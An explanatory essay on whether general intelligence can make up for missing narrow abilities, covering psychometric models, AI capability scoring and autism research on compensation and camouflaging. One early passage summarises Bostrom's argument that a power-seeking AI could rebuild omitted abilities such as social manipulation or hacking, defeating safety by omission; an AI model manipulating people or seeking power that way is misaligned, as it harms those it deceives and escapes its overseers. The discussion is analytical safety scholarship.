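# Can general intelligence make up for missing narrow abilities?

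## What the question means and how it can be tested

General intelligence is the ability to do well across many kinds of mental task. A narrow competence serves one kind, such as recognising faces, decoding print or judging a stranger's mood. The two usually go together, but some able adults cannot recognise their neighbours by sight, and some university students read well only because they have found a way round a lasting difficulty with the sounds of words. Psychologists study such people partly to learn whether strong general intelligence can make up for a missing skill, and what drawbacks this has. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) ask the same question about machines. They often call AI systems "jagged" because the systems do very well at some tasks and poorly at others that people find no harder. Some forecasts about advanced AI depend on whether the strengths will make up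 for the weaknesses.

### General and narrow abilities

The psychological idea of general intelligence comes from a pattern of correlations. Early in the twentieth century, the British psychologist Charles Spearman found that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the rest. Their marks in French and English, for instance, correlated at 0.67, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Later test batteries show the same pattern, which psychologists summarise with a single common factor called g. This statistic describes differences between people. Someone with a high g does better than others on most mental tests, but we can't tell from g what in the brain causes this.

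*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025), which proposes a way to score AI systems, describes the model of abilities behind nearly all the major IQ tests. The model has three layers, with general intelligence (g) at the top, broad abilities beneath it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. The two broad abilities that matter most here are fluid intelligence, which is solving new problems by reasoning, and crystallised intelligence, which is using knowledge and skills already learned. Each could make up for a weakness in a different way. A man who cannot sense that a colleague is annoyed might work it out on the spot from the clues, or he might remember that she was angry with him the last time she answered in single words.

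AI writers use "general intelligence" differently, to mean the ability to do well, or to learn quickly, across many kinds of task, including ones that nobody prepared the system for. Every ordinary person has this ability, but a chess program does not. This difference in meaning limits what studies of people can show about machines. A correlation with g reflects the effect of somewhat more general ability among people, who share most of their specialised abilities, so it is weaker evidence about a mind built without those specialised abilities.

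A deficit is a narrow ability that is far weaker than a person's other abilities would suggest. The standard example is dyslexia, a reading difficulty that neither low intelligence nor poor eyesight explains. When one ability is impaired and others are intact, psychologists call it a dissociation and take it as evidence that the abilities depend on partly separate mechanisms. This inference is safer when the opposite case is also found. If some patients can recognize words but not faces, faces may just be harder to recognize, but that can't be the explanation if other patients can recognize faces but not words.

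### Whether it can be done, and at what price

The question has two parts. The first is whether general ability can reach the same result as a dedicated skill. The second is how much extra time, effort, practice or computation it needs to match that skill, and a "yes" to the first doesn't settle this. For example, someone with no sense of direction can still get home by following a written list of turns, but she is slower, she has to concentrate on the list when she would rather talk to her passenger, and the list is useless when a road is closed.

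Much writing about AI concentrates on whether general intelligence can make up for missing narrow abilities. The best-known source is *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines that far exceed human intellect. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the book's sixth chapter, says that AI agents might have very different skill profiles and that a system with some narrow skills could produce others. A system strong in AI research, for example, might build its own social skills. Bostrom lists six abilities that would matter for an AI seeking power (improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money). If an AI can use one of these to produce another, then the lack of one offers less protection than it seems to.

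Bostrom's third chapter, which the same group summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, supplies the vocabulary for this. He distinguishes minds that think faster, minds made up of many smaller minds working together, and minds that think better. Each kind is especially good at different tasks, so they differ in "direct reach", meaning what they can do as they stand. But each could eventually produce the others, so their "indirect reach" is the same.

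Indirect reach has no time limit. If a system can take as long as it likes and rebuild itself along the way, almost any capable mind can reach a great deal, and the claim becomes hard to test. Bostrom does consider efficiency elsewhere in the chapter. He lists, as one advantage of digital minds, the possibility of powerful dedicated software, comparable to the human visual system, for fields where people have to rely on slow general reasoning. By his account, then, general reasoning is the slower method, and a system would do well to build a specialised part for a task it needs to perform well. Hardly anyone can do that to their own brain, and this difference matters when applying evidence about humans to machines.

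What Bostrom means by intelligence is also disputed. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* finds three conceptions in his book: the ability to perform most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can, a quantity measurable along a single dimension, and skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from means to ends. Under the first, an intelligent system has by definition few missing abilities to make up for. Under the third, a system could plan brilliantly but be unable to read faces, and whether its planning would get it through a negotiation is an empirical question.

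The question matters for safety because a developer might hope to keep a capable system harmless by leaving out one dangerous ability, such as manipulating people. That won't work if the system would rebuild the ability. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist whose review of the book the reading group quoted, objected to a different assumption, that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power.

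### Two ways that abilities can combine

Item response theory, which statisticians use to study exams, estimates people's skills and the difficulty of problems from a table of right and wrong answers. It includes two simple models of how a strength and a weakness combine, which make this vague question quantitative. *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT* (Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi, 2025) compares the two.

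Both use the logistic function, s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.50 at zero, 0.88 at 2 and 0.12 at −2. Let G be a person's general ability and N the narrow ability that a task calls on. In the full models each problem also has its own difficulty and its own weight for each skill; with those set aside, the models come down to this:

- Compensatory: probability of success = s(G + N)
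- Non-compensatory: probability of success = s(G) × s(N)

The compensatory model adds the two abilities together, so a surplus of one makes up for a shortage of the other, whereas the non-compensatory model requires a person to reach a separate minimum on each.

For someone with G = 2 and a marked deficit, N = −2, the compensatory model gives a probability of success of s(0), or 0.50. Raising G to 4 increases it to s(2), or 0.88. The non-compensatory model gives the same person 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.10, and raising G to 4 increases this only to about 0.12. Because s(G) cannot exceed 1, the probability of success in this model can never exceed s(−2), which is 0.12, however large G becomes.

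If the same two-unit improvement goes to the weakness instead, G stays at 2 and N rises from −2 to 0. The compensatory model again gives 0.88, because its result depends only on the sum of G and N. The non-compensatory model gives 0.88 × 0.50, or 0.44, more than four times the starting figure. A teacher or engineer who believes the compensatory model can therefore work on whichever ability is easier to improve, while one who believes the non-compensatory model has to work on the weaker ability.

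Tamano and colleagues illustrate the non-compensatory model with the equation x/5 + 3/10 = 2x, which a pupil can solve only by knowing both fractions and algebra. They associate this model with problems that need one skill *and* another, and the compensatory model with problems that need one skill *or* another. But a task can change from "and" to "or". With a calculator that handles fractions, the pupil needs only algebra. The ceiling of 0.12 therefore holds only if every way of doing the task requires the missing skill. Clever people often deal with a deficit by finding a way around it, and no formula with a fixed list of required skills can predict whether they will succeed. Neither model includes time or effort either, so a person who succeeds 88 per cent of the time might still need ten times as long as everyone else.

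Telling the models apart in real data is harder than the example suggests. Earlier researchers, whose work Tamano and colleagues review, generated artificial test results from the non-compensatory model and then fitted both models to them. On average the two models' errors were very similar, especially when the two skills were strongly correlated. The results differed for people who are strong in one skill and weak in the other. The compensatory model substantially underestimates their stronger skill. In that model a strength makes up for a weakness, so when these people fail anyway, the estimate of their strength drops. Since g is the name for skills that correlate, and most people have fairly even profiles, a study of ordinary people may tell us little about whether general intelligence can compensate. Most of the useful information comes from people with high general ability and a sharp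 deficit, who are rare.

Language models are another source of uneven profiles. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave 1,040 planning problems of eight kinds to language models from three families and compared how well the statistical models fit the answers. After a penalty for complexity, a non-compensatory model with two abilities fit best. The first ability was checking whether an action is possible and what it would change. The second was working out which situations are reachable and what must happen on the way to them. Larger language models and longer written reasoning improved the first ability but barely changed the second. Huang and colleagues conclude that a weakness in either ability can limit performance in a way that strength in the other cannot fully offset.

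The comparison is less decisive than it looks. The compensatory model they tested adds a system's two abilities with equal weight, which leaves a single unknown number, just as in the one-ability model. It was therefore almost certain not to improve on that model. A fairer competitor would let the weights vary between problems, as in the full version that Tamano and colleagues describe. The gain in predicting answers held back from the fitting was also modest, at 86.1 per cent correct against 84.7. The systems were open models of up to 27 billion parameters, well short of the strongest available. The study does support the claim that one overall planning ability describes these systems poorly, but this is a weaker claim than that compensation has a ceiling.

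The same choice between adding and multiplying arises in scoring artificial general intelligence (AGI). Fourati points out that averaging a system's results over many domains assumes that exceptional strength in some can offset severe weakness in others. He proposes a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p. At p = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as p falls the weakest domains count for more, until only the very weakest counts. He applied it to GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model that later ones have long overtaken. On the same test results over ten domains, the ordinary average was 58 per cent and his summary score, which covers every p from −1 to 1, was 24 per cent. Fourati defends the stricter score partly by saying that very uneven profiles in people go with impairment rather than high general intelligence. That may be true on average, but the studies of compensation examine how far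 people escape the impairment, and a scoring rule cannot settle that in advance.

### Compensation and remediation

When a person with a deficit starts to do better, either the deficit has shrunk (remediation) or it remains and the person has found another way to do the task (compensation). Livingston and Happé (2017) noted in *Conceptualising compensation in neurodevelopmental disorders* that researchers often used the term "compensation" but had never agreed on a definition. They proposed defining it as whatever contributes to improved behaviour "despite persisting core deficit(s)" in cognition or in the brain.

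Under this definition, compensation is a mismatch between a measure of behaviour, such as how well somebody reads or how smoothly a conversation goes, and a measure of the underlying ability. The second measure needs a test sensitive enough to find the deficit in a person who copes well. Dyslexia shows how the comparison works, because psychologists can measure its core problem, a difficulty in processing the sounds of words, separately from reading. Some people diagnosed with dyslexia as children read normally by adulthood. If the problem with sounds had gone away, or had only been slow to mature, they should do well on tests of it, but they do not. Even university students with no measurable trouble in ordinary reading or spelling show the deficit when a researcher has them name pictures as fast as they can. Their reading improved although the underlying problem remained, so something else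 must be helping them read.

A clinician who observes only behaviour cannot tell how large a person's deficit is, because compensation can hide it. Livingston and Happé illustrate this with imaginary people, each pulled down by a weight (the deficit) and held up by a balloon (the compensation). Someone with a heavy weight and a large balloon can float at the same height (the behaviour) as someone with little of either, and people with equal weights can float at very different heights if their balloons differ in size.

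They also distinguish shallow compensation from deep compensation. A blind person's white stick is shallow compensation because it prevents collisions but gives nothing like sight. Echolocation, finding one's way by the echoes of one's own clicks, is deep because it builds a map of the surroundings, as vision does, but in a different way. Their main example is autism. Many autistic people have trouble with theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. Laughing at a joke when everyone else does is shallow compensation, while working out why it was funny, by whatever route, would be deep.

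The table gives Livingston and Happé's predictions for a person with autism whose social life has improved. It includes a fourth possibility, that the ability was only delayed. They present all of this as hypothetical.

| What lies behind the improvement | Social behaviour | Tests of theory of mind | Further signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow compensation | Good in structured settings, poor when cues are fast or ambiguous | Clear deficit on sensitive tests; reasoning may solve those that ask outright | Effort; breakdown under stress |
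| Deep compensation | Good in structured and everyday settings | No clear deficit, though answers may be slow | Unusual brain activity during the task |
| Remediation | Good in structured and everyday settings | No deficit | No more effort than other people need |
| Delayed maturation | Good in structured settings, perhaps not in complex ones | No clear deficit | Slower judgements; trouble combining several cues |

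Deep compensation is hard to fit into this scheme. If it goes deep enough, the person passes the tests, and only slow answers or a brain scan would distinguish her from someone whose deficit has gone. Livingston and Happé accept that it will be very hard to measure and put their hopes in brain imaging. But an unusual pattern of brain activity shows that something differs, which does not by itself show that the person is using another route.

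A person's surroundings can also change behaviour while the deficit stays the same. Italian spelling is regular, so few Italian children are slow to learn to read, yet rapid picture naming still identifies those with dyslexia. Livingston and Happé call this kind of help scaffolding. They distinguish it from accommodation, where the symptoms remain visible but matter less, as when a socially awkward person finds work that rewards an eye for detail. Someone who seems to do better after changing jobs may therefore have compensated, or may have found work where the weakness seldom comes up.

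### Signs that the route is a costly one

If a general ability substitutes for a missing dedicated skill, this should have detectable effects. Livingston and Happé reason that general resources such as attention are limited and shared with other tasks, so using them continuously to compensate would exhaust them and impair whatever else the person is doing. Four signs follow from this, and researchers can look for each separately.

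Slowness is the easiest to measure. A person may reach the right answer as often as anyone but take longer, so a test that counts only correct answers can fail to detect the slowness. Slow answers alone are weak evidence, because some people are slow at everything and a skill that matured late may also be slow. The useful comparison is with the same person's speed on tasks that do not require the missing ability.

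Adding time pressure or a second task makes the test sharper. Suppose two people follow a conversation equally well, one by intuition and the other by reasoning through each remark, and a researcher then asks both to keep a running count of something else. Counting and reasoning draw on the same attention, so the performance of the person who reasons should drop more. Adults who have compensated for dyslexia show a similar pattern. They read significantly more slowly than others under a time limit, and they also fall behind in loud background noise. A person whose deficit was gone should show no such extra loss, so the test also helps to distinguish compensation from remediation.

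Poor transfer means that a method that works in one setting fails in another. A memorised rule, for example, may work only for the cases it came from. Clinicians often assess autism with the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule, a standard one-to-one session with a trained examiner in a quiet room. Livingston and Happé suspect that this is close to the ideal environment for compensation. Autistic adults who do well on such measures often report that they cannot keep up in unfamiliar, fast-moving social situations. Judging them by that score alone would overestimate what they can do elsewhere.

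Fatigue is the sign that people report most vividly, and it is also the hardest to interpret. Autistic adults say that appearing normal is tiring and stressful, and mental health problems are common among those diagnosed late, after years of managing without a diagnosis. Perhaps the years of effort caused these problems. But anxious people may also try harder to fit in, in which case the anxiety came before the compensation. In other cases, anxiety or depression may have hidden the autism from clinicians and so delayed the diagnosis. Livingston and Happé leave all three explanations open and call for studies that follow the same people over time.

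Any of these signs may be absent even when a person is compensating. Livingston and Happé expect deep compensation to be more flexible and to hold up better under stress and tiredness, and long practice might make a general route nearly as quick as the usual one. A route that takes extra effort is likely to produce some signs, but their absence could mean that the deficit has gone, that the person has found a good substitute, or that the test was too easy.

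### What can mislead

Doctors diagnose autism, dyslexia and similar conditions mainly from behaviour, so people who compensate well enough don't qualify for a diagnosis. Studies that recruit from clinics therefore draw on people whose compensation was incomplete or has broken down, and they will tend to understate what general ability can achieve. They may also overstate how exhausting compensation is, since exhaustion is one reason people go to a clinic. This seems to have biased research on autism in women. Among women with many autistic traits, those who are diagnosed are more likely to also have a low IQ, so the research leaves out the more able women. Livingston and Happé recommend looking in the general population for people who report many autistic traits and do poorly on tests of social understanding, but don't qualify for a diagnosis.

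Higher childhood IQ is among the strongest predictors that an autistic child will do well as an adult. This could be because intelligence compensates for the deficit, or because the brighter children were less impaired to begin with. The same problem arises with the siblings of autistic people. Many have some autistic traits but no diagnosis, and the usual explanation is that they inherited less genetic risk. Livingston and Happé suggest that some inherited a high risk and a greater capacity to compensate for it. Measuring genetic risk directly could separate the two explanations, since siblings who compensate should carry a high risk and those with a milder deficit should not. Causation may also run the other way. A child who finds ways to get along with others early on learns more from them, which could raise the IQ score that later appears to explain the child's success.

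A test for a deficit may reward intelligence. Many theory-of-mind tests tell a story and ask what a character believes. For example, a character puts chocolate in a drawer, someone moves it while she is out, and the person being tested must say where she will look for it. A person with little feel for other minds can solve this as a logic puzzle, and there is evidence that both children and adults do. The examiner then records normal theory of mind and misses the compensation. Some tests partly avoid this problem by asking no question and instead tracking whether the viewer looks ahead to the place where the character will search. Autistic adults who answer the spoken questions correctly often fail to look ahead in this way.

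Questionnaires introduce a different confound. In one study that Livingston and Happé describe, researchers tried to measure "camouflaging" as the gap between how autistic adults appeared to an observer and how they scored on internal measures, including a questionnaire about their own autistic traits. Women had the larger gap, partly because they reported more autistic traits on the questionnaire, which may reflect greater awareness of their difficulties rather than greater difficulties.

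## Reasoning in place of social intuition in autism

Autism is a lifelong condition that makes social communication difficult and usually brings repetitive behaviour or intense, narrow interests. In some able autistic adults, the social difficulty hardly shows. They make eye contact, ask after a colleague's weekend and laugh at the right moments, but they say they do this by deliberate thought, where other people rely on intuition. If they are right, they are using general reasoning in place of theory of mind.

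### From cue to response

Livingston, Colvert and colleagues (2018), in *Good social skills despite poor theory of mind*, give an example of a rule that such a person might learn for telling jokes from lies: somebody who says something that isn't literally true is probably joking if they are laughing, and probably lying if they aren't.

Suppose a colleague comes in soaked from the rain and says, laughing, that it's a beautiful day. A man who relies on the rule has to go through steps that most people don't notice in themselves. He has to notice that the remark is false and that she is laughing, remember that he has a rule for this, and apply it to conclude that she is joking. Then he has to pick a response, perhaps a laugh or a remark about sun cream, and deliver it before the conversation moves on.

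Noticing the cues takes attention, recalling the rule takes memory, and drawing the conclusion takes reasoning, mostly in words. Choosing the response takes executive function (the control processes that plan, inhibit and switch), because the man may first have to stop himself from pointing out that it is raining. A failure at any step spoils the result. The rule can also be wrong, because a joke differs from a lie in whether the speaker wants the listener to believe her, and laughter is only a visible sign of that. Under the rule, a joke told with a straight face counts as a lie, and a liar who giggles nervously seems to be joking.

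He could improve the rule by asking himself whether she has anything to gain, or whether she could expect anyone to believe her with water running off her coat. These questions are about her beliefs and intentions, so a man who can answer them by reasoning has acquired theory of mind without relying on intuition. In Livingston and Happé's terms, the laughter rule is shallow compensation, because it produces suitable behaviour but tells him little about what she is thinking, while reasoning about what she could expect is deep compensation. Laughing when others laugh is easier than either. Livingston and Happé counted such copying as shallow compensation, but in later work Livingston and her co-authors call it masking and treat it as separate from compensation. Many researchers use the looser term "camouflaging" for everything an autistic person does to hide being autistic.

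Livingston, Shah and Happé (2019), in *Compensatory strategies below the behavioural surface in autism*, asked 136 adults with social difficulties to describe their strategies in writing. Of these, 58 had an autism diagnosis and another 19 considered themselves autistic. Some accounts come close to deep compensation. People combined a gesture, a facial expression and the context to infer a state of mind, and one woman stored small patterns for each person to refer to later. Such strategies were hard to set up but could become "second nature". Livingston, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying compensatory strategies in adults with and without diagnosed autism*, drew a checklist of 31 strategies from the same accounts. One deep strategy is to borrow the values of a character from a book or television series and use them to work out what the other person must be thinking.

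### Correct answers and missing glances

People can be wrong about how they reach their conclusions, so these descriptions need support from experiments. In *Mindblind eyes*, Senju, Southgate and colleagues (2009) compared 19 adults with Asperger syndrome to 17 non-autistic adults. Clinicians at the time gave that diagnosis to autistic people with good language and intelligence. Both groups had an average IQ of about 115. All the autistic adults passed two standard false-belief tests, which are spoken puzzles like the one about the chocolate in the drawer. Everyone then watched a film showing the same kind of situation, but nobody asked them a question about it.

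In the film, a puppet puts a ball into one of two boxes. Two windows light up, a chime sounds, and an actress reaches through the window above that box to fetch the ball. Once the viewers had learned this sequence, they saw the actress turn away while the puppet moved the ball to the other box and then took it away. The windows lit up again. A viewer keeping track of the actress's beliefs should now look at the window above the first box, where she last saw the ball.

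Senju and colleagues measured how long each person looked at each window over six seconds. The non-autistic adults spent about 71 per cent of their window-looking time on the correct one, while the autistic adults divided theirs equally between the two. The autistic adults also looked less at the actress's face, but this doesn't seem to explain the result, because time spent on the face was unrelated to looking at the correct window in either group. The first glance went to the correct window in 13 of the 17 non-autistic adults and 8 of the 19 autistic adults, but this difference could easily be chance in groups this small.

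Senju and colleagues suggest that the autistic adults had learned to reason about beliefs in words when a question prompted them to. If so, the man in the office might be able to work out what his colleague believes, quickly and correctly, but still miss it because conversations seldom prompt him to try.

Findings from this method have since proved hard to replicate, mostly those with small children. Southgate and Senju had earlier reported that two-year-olds look at the correct window, which suggested that the ability comes before any explicit reasoning. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 toddlers using the original films, with help from two of the original authors. They found no sign that the children anticipated the action. *Implicit Theory of Mind under realistic social circumstances measured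 with mobile eye-tracking* lists many other failures with similar tasks.

The effect has a better replication record in adults. In *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with 115 adults and found the effect, although they had to exclude a very large number who failed to look ahead even in the practice films. *Why can some implicit Theory of Mind tasks be replicated* reports one more success with adults in a version like Senju's. The paper calls this success puzzling, because the same adults failed a simpler version and also looked ahead in a control film where the actress saw everything. Schuwerk and colleagues tested no autistic people, so their result supports only the non-autistic half of the comparison. According to *Social cognitive impairment and autism*, autistic people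 consistently have difficulty with such tasks. But if it isn't certain what the glances measure in anyone, the absence of these glances in autistic people is weaker evidence of a missing theory of mind than it seemed in 2009.

### Adolescents who do better than their theory of mind predicts

None of this shows that higher intelligence helps. To test that, researchers need people who have the same deficit but behave differently. Livingston and colleagues looked for them among 136 adolescents aged 10 to 15, 112 of them boys. All came from a twin study that had screened the general population, so the sample included some who had never been to a clinic. Of these adolescents, 101 met the full criteria for autism and 35 met looser ones.

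To measure theory of mind, the researchers showed short animations in which one triangle tries to influence what another thinks or feels. The adolescents described what was happening and received a score from 0 to 8. The task is unfamiliar, so a rule memorised for everyday use should give little help. The researchers measured social behaviour with the social part of the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule, the one-to-one session with a trained examiner, where a higher score means more symptoms. They then split the sample by both scores into four groups. Poor theory of mind meant a score at or below 4, the median of 75 non-autistic adolescents, and good social behaviour meant a symptom score at or below 7, the median of the autistic sample. The groups' averages were as follows.

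| | Low compensators | High compensators | "Deep" compensators | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | Poor | Poor | Good | Good |
| Social behaviour | Poor | Good | Good | Poor |
| Number of people | 40 | 42 | 34 | 20 |
| Theory-of-mind score (0–8) | 2.2 | 2.7 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Social symptoms | 12.1 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 10.4 |
| Full-scale IQ | 85.5 | 94.6 | 101.9 | 97.1 |
| Verbal IQ | 84.1 | 92.7 | 97.9 | 95.1 |
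| Non-verbal IQ | 89.2 | 97.5 | 106.2 | 99.6 |
| Executive function (0–100) | 74.8 | 83.5 | 82.2 | 80.8 |
| Self-reported anxiety (0–108) | 23.3 | 31.3 | 26.7 | 23.2 |

The high compensators had an average IQ nine points above the low compensators, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations (d), which is close to a medium effect by the usual convention in psychology. The groups overlapped widely, and a randomly chosen high compensator would have a higher IQ than a randomly chosen low compensator only about 63 per cent of the time. Executive function, which the researchers measured with tasks of inhibition, switching and planning, separated the groups better, with a d of 0.65 after adjusting for verbal IQ.

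Livingston and colleagues suggest that verbal intelligence in particular may help people learn social rules and scripts. The difference in verbal IQ was statistically significant (d = 0.49), while the difference in non-verbal IQ was not (d = 0.40, p = .07). But these effects are nearly the same size, so the results don't show that only verbal intelligence helps.

The high compensators may also have had less to compensate for. Their theory-of-mind scores were slightly better than those of the low compensators (d = 0.4, p = .09), a difference that isn't statistically significant but is almost as large as the difference in IQ. Livingston and colleagues argue against the idea that the high compensators had milder autism, because the groups did not differ reliably in repetitive behaviour, in attention to detail, or in how often the other twin was autistic too. But with about 40 people in each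 group, only a fairly large difference would have shown up. The other twin was autistic for about two-thirds of the low compensators and about half of the high compensators, which is the direction expected if the high compensators had milder autism.

The two groups with good theory of mind served as a check. If intelligence makes anyone look better in a structured session, the better-behaved of these groups should also have the higher IQ. Livingston and colleagues found no significant difference between the two in IQ or executive function, and concluded that both abilities matter specifically when theory of mind is poor. That is reasonable for executive function, where the effect shrank from 0.65 to 0.07, but doubtful for IQ. The effect was still 0.31 for full-scale IQ and 0.49 for non-verbal IQ, and with groups this small it could miss significance by chance. The researchers also made more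 than a dozen uncorrected comparisons between high and low compensators, and none of the significant results would survive a strict correction.

One finding suggests that the better behaviour was more than a performance for the examiner. Parents, who see their children in many settings, also reported fewer social symptoms in the high compensators, with an average score of 11.0 against 16.3.

Livingston and colleagues also looked at 67 non-autistic twins of the autistic adolescents. Nine of them scored between 0 and 2 on the triangles, which would fit the earlier suggestion that some siblings compensate for an inherited risk. The full group of 29 who scored 4 or less are weaker candidates, because the median for ordinary adolescents was 4, meaning at least half of them scored that low too.

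### Intelligence or executive function

Lai, Lombardo and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying and exploring camouflaging in men and women with autism*, found no significant link between camouflaging and IQ in 30 autistic men and 30 autistic women (correlation 0.14). As described earlier, the study scored camouflaging as the gap between outward behaviour and internal measures, which included a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes. The score did correlate significantly (0.31) with performance on a Go/No-Go task, which measures attention and self-restraint by having people press a key at one signal and hold back at another. This link was clear only in the women, but the difference between the sexes was uncertain.

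The two studies disagree less about IQ than they seem to. The effect size of 0.47 in the adolescents corresponds to a correlation of about 0.23, assuming two groups of equal size. Lai and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.14 in 60 people, which is compatible with a true value from about −0.12 to 0.38, so they could well have missed an effect as large as the one in the adolescents. Their adults also had an average IQ of 115 and no intellectual disability, while many of the adolescents had IQs well below 100. Perhaps intelligence helps up to a certain level and adds little after that, though nobody has tested this directly.

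Both studies found a link with executive function. This fits the mechanism because a person who knows the right rule still has to retrieve it in time, suppress a first impulse and drop the rule when the topic changes. Livingston and Happé also cite one study in which executive function predicted the everyday living skills of autistic children and young adults better than general intelligence did.

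High IQ doesn't guarantee competence in daily life. In 2020, Gail Alvares and colleagues reported on 2,225 autistic children and adolescents in Australia, whose parents had described their practical skills, such as communicating, looking after themselves and getting on with others. These skills were close to what IQ would suggest among those with an intellectual disability, but well below it among those without one. Alvares and colleagues concluded that IQ is a poor guide to how much help a child needs, and that clinicians should stop using the label "high-functioning autism" on the basis of a normal IQ alone. The children might have managed even less well with a lower IQ, so the result doesn't rule out compensation, but it does show that intelligence usually falls far short of closing the gap.

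Intelligence may support some kinds of compensation more than others. Livingston and colleagues counted the strategies that 117 adults with social difficulties described, and compared the counts with each person's level of education, a rough substitute for IQ. Better-educated people reported more shallow strategies (a correlation of 0.25) but no more deep ones (0.02), which is surprising because deep strategies seem to need more reasoning. However, the measure is crude because it doesn't capture how well the strategies worked, and most of the participants were educated women who had volunteered. If the pattern holds up, intelligence mainly gives a person more rules, and a flexible understanding of others depends on something else, such as practice or skill at spotting patterns.

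### How well it works outside the laboratory

Most people who use these strategies think they work. In Livingston and colleagues' survey of 136 adults, 128 rated their strategies as somewhat or extremely successful. But in their written answers, 88 described a limit beyond which the strategies were too slow or too rigid. Unexpected turns in a conversation were especially hard. One man thought he could make all the right choices if he could make them "offline", with time to reflect. Another compared his social skills to a foreign language that a person may speak well but never like a native. Noise, bright light and groups made social situations harder, whereas a doctor's appointment, with one other person and a clear purpose, was manageable.

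The strategies also worked better in short encounters than in long ones. Several people could get through a job interview but had trouble keeping the job. Others made acquaintances but could not turn them into friends. This is what one would expect if a person has good rules for recurring situations, such as greetings and small talk, but has to improvise in the rest.

Evidence of how other people judge camouflaging is harder to find and less favourable. *Camouflage and masking behavior in adult autism*, a review of 16 studies, describes one in which 40 autistic and 40 non-autistic adults filled in a camouflaging questionnaire. The autistic adults scored higher, but a person's score did not predict the first impression they made on others. Such questionnaires ask about conscious strategies, and *A comparison of self-report and discrepancy measures of camouflaging* points out that a person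 may use a strategy often but with little effect.

The other method, which compares behaviour with an underlying ability, also has weaknesses. Hannon, Mandy and Hull (2022), in *A comparison of methods for measuring camouflaging in autism*, note that Livingston and colleagues set their cut-offs at the medians of particular samples, so the same adolescent might be a high compensator in one study and a low compensator in another. A difference score such as Lai's rises when someone behaves well for any reason, whether or not they used effort or strategy. Hannon and colleagues also compared the methods in autistic young people. The difference score correlated at only 0.20 with the young people's own reports of camouflaging, with a margin of error that includes zero, and at 0.46 with their parents' reports. Studies of people who try hard to compensate and studies of people who succeed at it may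 therefore be about largely different people.

### The price in effort and mental health

Russell Lehmann, an autistic man quoted by Livingston and Happé, credits his improvement since childhood to "nothing but grueling, demanding, exhausting work". In the survey by Livingston and colleagues, 128 of 136 people gave an example of mental strain. One woman had so little energy left after a day's work that she could not keep her house clean or feed herself.

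The ratings are more mixed than the quotations. When asked directly, 47 per cent of respondents called their strategies tiring, but 30 per cent called them energising. Among people with a diagnosis, 56 per cent found them tiring, compared with 29 per cent of those who neither had a diagnosis nor thought of themselves as autistic. People with more severe difficulties may have to work harder for the same result, and exhausted people may also be more likely to seek a diagnosis.

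Several studies link compensation and camouflaging to poor mental health, though the details vary. Among the adolescents, high compensators reported more anxiety than low compensators (d = 0.53, p = .054), chiefly more social fears, panic and general worry. Their parents reported no such difference. Livingston and colleagues suggest that parents underestimate the anxiety of children who appear to be coping, which is plausible, but only about 30 families in each group returned the questionnaires. Among the adults Lai and colleagues studied, camouflaging was related to depression but not to anxiety. The link with depression was strong in men (a correlation of 0.53) and absent in women (0.03), which they suggest may be because women have had more practice at camouflaging. *Camouflage and masking behavior in adult autism* lists a larger study of 305 autistic adults, in which people who reported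 more camouflaging also reported more anxiety and depression. It also lists a study of 156 women that found a link between camouflaging and suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

None of these studies followed people over time, so they can't show whether compensating makes people anxious or anxious people compensate more. The survey suggests that both happen. Many participants said that anxiety drove them to compensate and that compensating then wore them out. They attributed their low mood largely to the isolation and brooding that followed when compensating failed. Those who compensated less as they grew older because they had found surroundings that suited them reported better health. If these accounts are right, part of the harm comes from strategies that don't work well enough, and part comes from people having nowhere they can stop using them.

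### Whether theory of mind is what is missing

All of this assumes that autistic people have a deficit in theory of mind, which some researchers deny. The psychologist Morton Ann Gernsbacher and Melanie Yergeau, a scholar of rhetoric, argued in 2019 that the claim has failed empirically. Many autistic people pass the tests, and many non-autistic people fail them, for example because of language difficulties. Several well-known findings have not replicated. Different tests of theory of mind often fail to correlate with one another, and they predict social behavior poorly.

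The last of these objections is the most serious for the adolescent study, whose method depends on poor theory of mind normally leading to poor social behaviour. Of the 82 adolescents with poor theory of mind, 42 (51 per cent) behaved well, compared with 34 of the 54 (63 per cent) with good theory of mind. A gap of that size could be chance. Either half of those with the deficit had compensated for it, or performance with the triangles has little to do with behaviour in the session, and the "high compensators" just happened to do badly on one measure and well on another that is only loosely related. On the second reading, the higher IQ of this group shows only that bright adolescents do somewhat better in a structured session with an adult. The best reply available to Livingston and colleagues is that executive function separated good from poor behaviour only where theory of mind was poor.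 There would be no reason for that pattern if the triangles measured nothing relevant, but it is a single result from a modest sample.

Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, made a different objection in 2012. He argued that when an autistic and a non-autistic person misunderstand each other, the failure is mutual, because each struggles to understand a mind unlike their own. In his view, psychologists have measured only one side of this "double empathy problem", and have attributed the difficulty to autistic people because most people are not autistic.

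Some of the survey evidence supports Milton. Many of the adults who wrote to Livingston and colleagues said that they understood atypical minds better than typical ones. One woman wrote that her conversations with autistic people, "who speak my language", nearly always went well, and that having to pretend was exhausting. But participants also said that compensating was harder when the other person had social difficulties, because they had to do more of the work themselves. Milton's account also fits some experiments better than others. A mismatch between kinds of mind explains why small talk with a stranger might go wrong, but it doesn't obviously explain why anyone would fail to anticipate where an actress will reach for a ball, since reaching for a ball involves no particularly non-autistic way of thinking.

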